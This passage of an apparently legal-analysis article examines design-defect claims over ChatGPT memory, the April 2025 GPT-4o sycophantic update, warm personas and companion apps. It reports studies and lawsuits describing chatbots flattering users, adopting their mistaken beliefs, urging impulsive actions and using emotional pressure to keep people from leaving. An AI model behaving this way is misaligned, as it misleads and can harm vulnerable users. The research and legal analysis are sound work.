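The model then answers with her complaint in its context. It may not have the point about the baby, because some systems take notes only on what the user said. Commercial chatbots often skip the retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these chatbots usually add the same notes at the start of every chat, whatever the user is about to ask.

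OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing the first version on a small group of users in February 2024 and had opened it to free and paying users by September 5. That version kept a list of "saved memories", which ChatGPT wrote during conversations, mostly when given a strong cue such as a request to remember something.

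On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations as well. Free users got a lighter version that June. A background process, which the company calls "dreaming", now went through many chats and worked out what to keep without anyone asking it to. Users could still choose saved memories alone, both kinds or neither, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*

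The current version dates from about June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the whole system is now built on the background process. This process keeps a summary of the user and updates it over time, so that a trip to Singapore first listed as planned is later listed as past. Depending on the user's plan and country, ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Users can read and correct the summary, and a list of sources may appear under a reply that used personal information, but OpenAI warns in its help article *Memory in ChatGPT* that neither is complete. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact entirely, a user has to find it in the saved memories, summary, chats, files and connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs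 of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off stops the personalization but does not stop what the company describes as limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

Parents can manage memory on a linked teenager's account. The current version of memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated business workspaces, where OpenAI tells customers that its agreement on protecting health data does not cover it.

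### Two allegations that pull in opposite directions

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature deepened Adam's dependence on it. Adam left the feature on, and ChatGPT allegedly stored his values, tastes and philosophical beliefs and tailored its replies to them. Over time, his parents say, it built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile about Adam that it leveraged to keep him engaged".

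In a newer lawsuit, the parents of a 19-year-old student accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT use his history of substance use to shape later replies (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*). A pharmacist would want to know that history as a reason for caution, but the family alleges that it made the chatbot's answers feel personal and safe. OpenAI responded that the student had used an earlier version that is no longer available.

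The other allegation is that OpenAI stored warning signs and did not act on them. Michael Lines, a Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, had told ChatGPT months earlier that he had bipolar disorder. In the month of the attempt, he began to write that he was the son of man. His lawyers argue in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that weeks of grandiose claims from someone with "a stated history of bipolar disorder" should have triggered a flag. Neither the diagnosis nor a question about scripture is alarming by itself, and only a system that compares conversations could have detected the combination. In the Carrier complaint, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI stored a user's disclosures for months and never alerted a crisis provider.

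Lines makes both allegations, which are compatible because a company can use what it knows about someone to hold his attention and fail to use it to protect him. But they call for different remedies. A court that accepted the first would want OpenAI to keep less information about its users, while one that accepted the second would want it to keep more, or at least to study what it has.

The dates make the first allegation harder to prove. Lines's suicide attempt was in late March 2025, and Adam Raine died on April 11, one day after OpenAI extended memory to all past conversations. Unless the company was already testing that version on their accounts, both used the 2024 version for nearly all this time. OpenAI now compares the 2024 version to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. That doesn't seem to describe a comprehensive psychiatric profile, but the company was announcing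 a replacement and had a reason to understate what the old version could do. A few notes may also be enough to support the allegation if one of them recorded that a 16-year-old called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", as the Raines allege.

A long chat can also be mistaken for use of the memory feature. Lines's lawyers describe ChatGPT recalling earlier conversations on April 8, 2025. If he was still typing in the same chat, the model could have drawn on the earlier messages without the memory feature. The saved notes should show which happened, so plaintiffs who blame memory need to get those notes from OpenAI.

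Most of the Raines' evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores each message for risk and is separate from memory. It allegedly flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April, yet the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm. An alarming trend over several months was therefore invisible in the check on that image, which is a better argument for looking across sessions than anything in the complaint about psychiatric profiles. Other cases do not need that argument. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that Joshua Enneking spent hours on the day he died describing imminent plans, which OpenAI would not have needed memory of earlier chats to notice.

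### Experiments on memory and sycophancy

Researchers have tested whether stored information about a user makes a model more sycophantic, which is a narrower claim than the plaintiffs make. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students each send a chatbot about 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

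Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that the researchers distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
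| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a far more harmful effect than the conversations it came from. The profile contains less information, so the information alone can't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize the reply is responsible. If they are right, a plaintiff should blame that instruction at least as much as the profile. Some of the effect also doesn't depend on personal details, since filler conversations without any raised the rate by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

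Both sides in a lawsuit could use the GPT 5.1 result. OpenAI could argue that memory does not inherently make a chatbot sycophantic, and a plaintiff could reply that OpenAI has therefore shown that a safer design is possible. Neither side could rely on the result heavily. The researchers built their own simple memory because companies do not offer their commercial memory features to outside programmers. The study also used two weeks of student queries, which are very different from months of nightly conversations about despair.

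Bensal and colleagues tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot. They simulated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model abandoned a previously correct answer and adopted the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation, compared with 41.2% when it received notes from Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science and medicine questions, the rate stayed below 4% with all three systems.

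The example of the two sisters probably explains this. When the simulated chatbot criticized the user's belief instead of supporting it, the rate for Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but the rate for Mem0 barely changed. Mem0 had mostly kept what the user said and dropped the chatbot's reply. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. But in a case like Lines's, a person with a delusion is unlikely to admit the mistake.

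*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, complicates this. It tested seven memory systems on two models by asking factual questions after a user had mentioned something misleading. Without memory, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly and followed the misleading remark on 19%. With memory systems, it got 56% to 63% right and followed the remark on 32% to 43%. Giving it the full conversation instead had a similar effect, with 62% right and the remark followed on 33%, so bad note-taking cannot be the whole problem. The two studies may differ because of the models they used, since the larger ones in the earlier study coped well with full transcripts. On these results, a plaintiff's expert who blames memory will have to rule out the length of the conversation as the cause.

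The numbers in *PersistBench* are the most dramatic and the easiest to misuse. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a set of notes and a question that called for a neutral answer, and the median model failed 97% of the sycophancy tests. The researchers had kept questions that other models had already failed, and they counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so the figure does not show how often memory distorts an ordinary conversation. The results are more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o, the model at issue in *Raine* and *Lines*, failed 88% of these tests, and GPT-5.2 failed 59%. GPT-4o also failed to make full use of helpful notes 53% of the time, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the benefits of memory in that model outweighed its risks.

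These experiments support the Raines' claim that stored notes can make replies more agreeable. They did not measure whether anyone became dependent on a chatbot or came to harm, so the rest of the Raines' theory needs other evidence.

### Alternative designs and their costs

Under the risk-utility test, a jury would compare ChatGPT's memory with a specific safer version. Turning memory off by default for minors is the easiest to defend as practical, because the switch already exists and OpenAI leaves the feature off for some business customers. That default might well have made a difference to Adam Raine, who never changed his settings. The inconvenience would be modest, since a 15-year-old would have to explain her coursework or her dyslexia again in each new chat unless she turned memory on.

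Treating minors differently reduces other users' privacy, because the company has to estimate or check everyone's age. (Adam's case might not have required that if ChatGPT had already recorded that he was 16.) The benefit is also uncertain. A teenager who talks for four hours in one chat gives the model plenty of personal material even without persistent memory, and the change would not help Lines, who is in his thirties.

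In February 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as a user's health, unless the user asked it to. Lines's lawyers allege that ChatGPT saved his diagnosis to his profile anyway. OpenAI's help article now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

Under this design, a user with epilepsy would have to mention it every time she asked about exercise or medication, and could get dangerous advice if she forgot. Lines's diagnosis is also what made his religious claims alarming, so excluding it from memory would address his first allegation but defeat his second. Excluding health information alone might also do little to reduce sycophancy, because it would leave the worse categories untouched. In *PersistBench*, health questions had the lowest average failure rate, at 89%, compared with 96% for questions about identity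 and 99% for questions about money.

Filtering notes by relevance has a similar problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model choose which notes to pass on, sycophancy barely changed, presumably because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is relevant to that subject. A much stricter filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful notes from 20% to 97%, which leaves little reason to keep memory on.

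A company could instead use memory only to detect risk across sessions and keep it out of ordinary replies. Users would lose the continuity of memory, while the company would still hold a record of their worst moments. Some would stop confiding in the chatbot, and others would object that they had turned memory off to prevent such a record.

The other drawback is false alarms. Lines's lawyers cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. (The lawyers also say that 800,000 a week show signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000.) A detector that caught 90% of the 1.2 million and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly flag about 1.1 million people each week and wrongly flag about 8 million, so about seven in eight alerts would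 be mistaken. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, about four in ten would be.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alert does. Eight million unnecessary calls to parents or the police would be a disaster, and some would expose a teenager to an abusive parent, but making the chatbot a little more careful in that many conversations would do very little harm. Judging several weeks of messages should also produce fewer mistakes than judging one, although a system that waits for a pattern will sometimes act too late.

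OpenAI would have trouble calling this impractical, because it already does some of it. It still uses context for limited safety purposes when memory is off, and Ticong reports that in May 2026 it announced training to help ChatGPT recognize "subtle or evolving cues" of risk. It has not given up personalization to do so, which suggests that a company can detect risk without losing continuity, though the privacy concern remains.

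The experiments also suggest a change that would preserve more of memory's usefulness. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary that covered both sides of each conversation. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%, and the model's score on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that the notes might contain opinions or misconceptions cut sycophancy only to 26.5% and slightly reduced recall. When Xiang and colleagues told a model to use memory cautiously, its performance on tasks that required personalization dropped by 13% to 21%.

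A jury that accepted the figures for the summary would find almost no loss of usefulness to weigh against the reduction in risk. The researchers warn that their version cannot update old summaries and would probably get worse as a user's history grew. They also published the work more than a year after Adam Raine died, which matters less in California, where a design is judged in hindsight, than in states that don't do this. A family relying on the research would still have to produce the notes from its own case and show that they left out something that would have changed the chatbot's replies.

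## Warm personas and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company has named memory as one of several changes that may have made the model sycophantic. Plaintiffs who object to a chatbot's manner usually have to guess what caused it, but for this update OpenAI published two accounts of what it had changed in training and why it went ahead with the release.

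### How users' approval entered the reward

A company can make a chatbot warm by training it on example replies that people or other models have written in a warm style. It can also use preference training, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. A quicker method is to add a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation.

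According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores replies in preference training on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is about to lend his savings to someone he met online. One reply praises his generosity, and another asks how well he knows the person. The cautious reply scores 8 out of 10 on the older signals and 4 on users' ratings, while the flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the cautious reply wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for half, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6. Training then makes flattery more common for everyone, including people who never rate a reply, although nobody at the company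 asked for it.

Those numbers are invented, but OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. The user trial could hardly have revealed the model's flattery, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and users' approval had probably helped cause that flattery. The safety tests focused mainly on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

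Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favorable, and later said that was the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, it acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

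This history weakens the objection that a chatbot's manner is not a design if it emerged in training. OpenAI staff chose the new training signal and released the update despite the testers' unease, even though nobody there designed the flattery. A plaintiff pleading negligence could add that OpenAI had no release test for a risk its staff had already discussed. OpenAI would answer that it noticed the problem within two days and had reversed the update by the middle of the next week.

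### The earlier version as an alternative design

The previous version of GPT-4o is an unusually good reasonable alternative design for a plaintiff who blames the April update, because OpenAI was selling it the week before and it did the same jobs for the same customers. No expert would have to build a prototype or estimate its cost, and OpenAI itself described the older version's responses as "more balanced". The update's known advantage was that a small group of users had liked it.

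Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an injury as proof of a defect, because allowing it would discourage repairs. California courts apply a similar rule to negligence claims but not to strict liability claims. Neither rule should matter much here, because the safer version of GPT-4o existed before the update.

The dates are a bigger problem. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The version that OpenAI restored afterward is probably the one he was using in his last days. If so, it is the same product that his parents call defective, and they need to propose a different design as the safer alternative. OpenAI also admitted that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". His parents can still use that admission as evidence of what the company knew if they can show that the discussions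 began early enough.

Someone harmed during the few days of the update would still have to prove that the earlier version would have answered differently and that the difference mattered. One way to test this would be to run the person's logged messages through both versions many times, since replies vary, and compare the results. This method becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, because what people type depends on the last reply they got. It also requires OpenAI to have kept both versions.

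OpenAI's records might be more useful than either postmortem. The update and its reversal amounted to a brief natural experiment involving the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could compare how long the same users chatted, and how often its software flagged their messages for self-harm, in the days before, during and after the update. Its published accounts don't include this comparison, but plaintiffs could ask for the data.

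### Warmth, sycophancy and claims to be human

Complaints tend to treat warmth, sycophancy and claims to be human as one feature, a humanlike persona. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is going to resign tonight in an angry email to her boss. A warm chatbot might say that she sounds exhausted and could feel differently in the morning. A sycophantic one might coldly tell her that her plan is justified and provide a draft. If the chatbot says it once walked out of a job too, it is claiming to be human. A single reply could do all three, but a company would need a different fix for each.

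*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of warmth and sycophancy separately in an experiment with 804 people. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's reply. The reply either took their side or did not, and its style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Replies that took their side raised participants' belief that they were right by about 62% and reduced their willingness to make amends by about 28%. The style had no significant effect on either.

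The effects of sycophancy were smaller, at 25% and 10%, when another 800 people discussed their own real conflicts in a live chat. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's tone is unlikely to reduce these effects. That weakens any claim based only on a chatbot's friendliness. However, each participant had only one exchange with the AI, and tone might matter more after several months.

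In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation (a human name, uneven response times, informal language) separately from its warmth. Each change made the chatbot seem more human, even though participants knew it was an AI. Neither reliably increased trust, and a design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another.

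The same researchers had earlier asked 1,100 people what made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of the replies, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. Megan Garcia's lawyers, who objected to dots that imitated typing, could cite those answers, though they don't prove that seeming human does any harm.

### Training a model to be warm

Warmth would matter more to a court if training a chatbot to be warm also made it sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies more warmly, with instructions to preserve their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. They then tested the original and warm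 versions on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The article's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, much higher than the average on plain questions. A lawyer who quotes the summary's figure should expect the other side's expert to point out the difference.

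The researchers made a good attempt to rule out other explanations. Apart from the smallest Llama, the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length, the average rise in error rate was still 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training.

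The cold version of GPT-4o was about as accurate as the original. This complicates lawsuits over GPT-4o, because making the model colder than the one OpenAI sold might not have made it more accurate. However, Ibrahim and colleagues used the August 2024 version, and OpenAI changed the model's personality several times after that.

The averages also do not prove causation in an individual case. Across the four kinds of question, warmth raised errors by about 60% relative to the original rate. If an original model makes ten mistakes, its warm version makes about sixteen, and the original would probably have made ten of those too. Someone harmed by one wrong answer could use these figures to show only about a 38% chance that warmth caused the error. The questions also had clear right answers, unlike most of what a distressed person asks a chatbot.

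### Randomized trials with users

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether a warm persona creates dependence. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences, so the trial combined warmth with claims to be human.

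In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and others talked to a more emotionally engaging one.

The third trial, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so the trial tested agreement rather than warmth.

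| Trial and comparison | Significant differences | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | Sadness when chats ended, up 6.0 points out of 100; feeling understood, up 10.3; wish for future AI companionship, up 5.8 | Emotional health, social health, how helpful people found the chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues: engaging voice or text | Slightly less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for time spent | Socializing with real people |
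| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral | Satisfaction with real-life interactions, 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 | Time spent with others, feeling understood by others, intellectual humility |

The first trial comes closest to what the Raines allege. Relationship-seeking chatbots became less appealing over the month, but people's sadness at the end of conversations grew. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into that group. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, there was one more for every 11 people.

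Other findings in that trial favor the companies. Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model and then fell, so a warmer persona is not always riskier. The typical model released in 2025 was a little below the peak. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats mostly made no difference, which weakens the claim that memory deepens dependence.

The second trial is only weak evidence in favor of an engaging persona. It compared voice with text as well as one manner with another, and it adjusted for time spent, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If a persona harms people by keeping them in the conversation, that adjustment could hide the harm. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent in every group, but they chose how long to talk, so the loneliness may have come first.

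*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial that also found no overall effect. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games, and the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their human relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

These averages can't rule out rare and severe harm. Suppose a persona seriously injured one user in 100,000 each month. A trial with 2,028 people would almost certainly include no such case, but 500 million users would mean 5,000 injuries a month. The trials also involved a few minutes of use a day, compared with the nearly four hours that the Raines allege. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers about a year and reports that Character.AI users who relied more on AI companionship later had less human contact and lower well-being. But it was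 not an experiment, and only 439 of the 1,182 initial respondents completed the second survey.

### The two tests for a defect

A plaintiff can hardly call a chatbot's warmth unexpected under the consumer-expectations test, because it is obvious from the first reply. It is less obvious that a sympathetic reply may be less accurate or impartial than it seems. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a summary of research by Cheng and colleagues, notes that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, so users apparently expect impartial advice and cannot tell when they are not getting it.

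A plaintiff could use that to claim that the product was less safe than it appeared. But jurors don't know from everyday experience how much accuracy a chatbot should give up to be friendly, so under *Soule* a court would probably apply the risk-utility test to that question.

When a danger is hidden, plaintiffs may also have a claim for failure to warn. A label that only identifies the speaker as an AI may not help much. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, with 801 people, sycophantic advice had about the same effect whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person.

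The April update would be hard to defend in a risk-utility comparison with the version it replaced, but warmth in general is much easier to defend. An empathetic, non-judgmental tone is among the qualities people value most in emotional support from a chatbot, according to *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026). Users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described a safe place to vent, and they generally knew that the sympathy was artificial. Warmth may also keep people in a beneficial program. In a test of exercise-coaching chatbots, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) links the unempathetic version to 50% of the dropouts and the empathetic one to 17%.

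The most important benefit of warmth may be candor. Someone who has told nobody about suicidal thoughts might tell a chatbot that answers kindly, and the chatbot can then suggest a crisis line or a friend. A jury that considered only the dangers of warmth would miss this benefit. The effect was small in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though. Participants were only 2.5 points more willing to disclose personal information to the relationship-seeking versions than to the cold ones, and the average across all versions was 68 out of 100. But they were ordinary adults talking about assigned subjects, and someone in crisis might react very differently to a cold reply.

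A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose a warm chatbot that is willing to disagree as the alternative design, rather than a cold one. It would preserve most of the comfort and address the behavior that changed people's judgment. The three-week trial suggests this is feasible, since its researchers removed the sycophancy through written instructions without changing the tone. The Stanford team found that even making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether training can make a commercial model both warm and accurate. A company could also argue that its chatbot's tone is protected expression.

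Removing claims of a personal relationship seems likely to hurt a chatbot's appeal even less, and might not hurt it at all. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people liked and trusted chatbots less when they claimed to have a relationship with the user. However, reminders that the chatbot is an AI also made it less likable, which a company could fairly call a drawback.

Users do prefer agreement, and companies will use this as a defense. After trying all three styles, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. But OpenAI weakened this defense when it wrote that releasing the April update on the basis of users' approval was a mistake.

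### Users' attachment to GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost something they cared about, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. (It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.)

OpenAI could present the protests as evidence of utility, because people who had used both models wanted the warmer one enough to pay for it. The protesters were adults describing their own experience, and assuming that all of them were unwell would be condescending.

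A plaintiff could cite the same protests as evidence of the danger, because a software change had left large numbers of people in distress. After August 2025, OpenAI could not easily claim that such attachment was unforeseeable, although the protests do not establish what it knew in April.

Distress at losing a product is poor evidence of how much good it was doing. In the four-week trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, even though they felt less understood by the chatbot than they had at first. Such distress is also poor evidence of injury, because 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more as they wanted it more, as people do with many harmless things. Most of the users who protested were not the ones whose families are suing.

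In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) ask whether a person is worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Someone could be better off with GPT-4o than with nobody to talk to, but worse off than with an equally warm and more honest chatbot. American courts mostly make the second comparison in design-defect cases, so a user's sincere gratitude to GPT-4o would not settle whether its design was defective.

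The same article lists a companion's vulnerability to being discontinued as a harmful trait in itself. If that is correct, a company that has sold an overly warm persona cannot protect every user by switching it off overnight, because some of the most attached users may be the least able to cope with losing it.

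## Unprompted messages and conversations without limits

A warm persona may make people want to talk to a chatbot for longer, but companies can also affect the time people spend more directly, by having the chatbot write first or by letting a conversation run for as long as the user keeps typing. Lawyers can describe both features with little reference to what the chatbot says, so the features are attractive targets for design-defect claims. There is less evidence that either feature injures people than there is for sycophancy.

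### Messages that the chatbot sends first

The clearest example of unprompted messaging is a feature Meta has tested. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) relayed a July 2025 Business Insider report about characters that follow up on earlier conversations. In one example, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user a harmonious day and asks about new soundtracks. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the training documents said the project would help "improve re-engagement and user retention".

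Meta put some limits on the test. According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, a character could write only within 14 days of a conversation, and only to someone who had already asked it at least five questions. It would not write again if the user ignored it. It also had to avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised them. That exception is worrying because if someone had told a character about feeling hopeless, the character could have brought it up again.

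OpenAI's versions give the user more control. In January 2025 it introduced Tasks, which let subscribers schedule an action and get a notification by email or phone. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a daily reminder to practice guitar, which is barely an unprompted message because the user asked for it. Pulse, which reached some subscribers that September, went further by researching subjects on its own and sending updates drawn from the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced, "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation."

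OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, explains that proactive features are most useful when they are personalized, lead to action and let the user steer, and it directs people to scheduled tasks instead. These tasks can now also watch for changes, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of checking a Gmail account every hour for news of a package. This history would help a plaintiff who needs to show a reasonable alternative design, because OpenAI itself concluded that people get more from proactive messages they can control.

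The evidence of outreach at Character.AI is slight, apart from the emails that the company allegedly sent to Megan Garcia's son.

None of the trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots tested unprompted messages. K.G.M. blamed constant notifications among other features, but her jury did not have to say which feature harmed her. Company records could fill some of this gap, since they should show when each message went out and whether the user opened the app in the next few minutes. A plaintiff whose longest sessions regularly began that way would have concrete evidence for a jury, though he might have opened the app anyway. If Meta compared people who got follow-up messages with people who did not, its results would show how much extra use those messages caused.

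Even with that evidence, the plaintiff would have to overcome the reasoning of the judge who rejected the claim over Snapchat's trophies and held that a company's choice of when to speak is itself protected. A setting that keeps follow-ups off until the user asks for them might fare better than a court-imposed schedule, since the user would decide.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A reply that discourages someone from leaving is not an unprompted message, because the user has just written. It affects how a session ends rather than how it starts, and the alleged defect is mostly in the wording. Plaintiffs sometimes describe both as tricks to increase engagement, but turning off every notification would not by itself stop a chatbot from discouraging people from leaving.

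In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, with 200 conversations per app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of them judged whether the reply used emotional pressure. It did in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish, a wellness app.

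The paper's summary calls these "1,200 real farewells" and reports manipulation in 37% of them. The apps' replies were real, but the users were simulated. The 37% is also an average across five apps that excludes Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies modeled on those the apps send, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, among other things, how much the company deserved to be sued.

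| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Deserves to be sued (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 17 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 17 |
| Grabs the user's arm in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 37 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 20 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 16 |
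| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 31 |

The hint was the most effective tactic, and people who read it rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but were no more inclined to sue. How angry a reply makes jurors may therefore not show how long it keeps people talking. A plaintiff relying on consumer expectations would find it much easier to argue about the reply about grabbing the user's arm than about the hint.

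The paper's claim that manipulation increases engagement "by up to 14×" presumably refers to the number of messages, which started from a very low base. The hint kept people for about 82 extra seconds. Curiosity explained why they stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite to the software.

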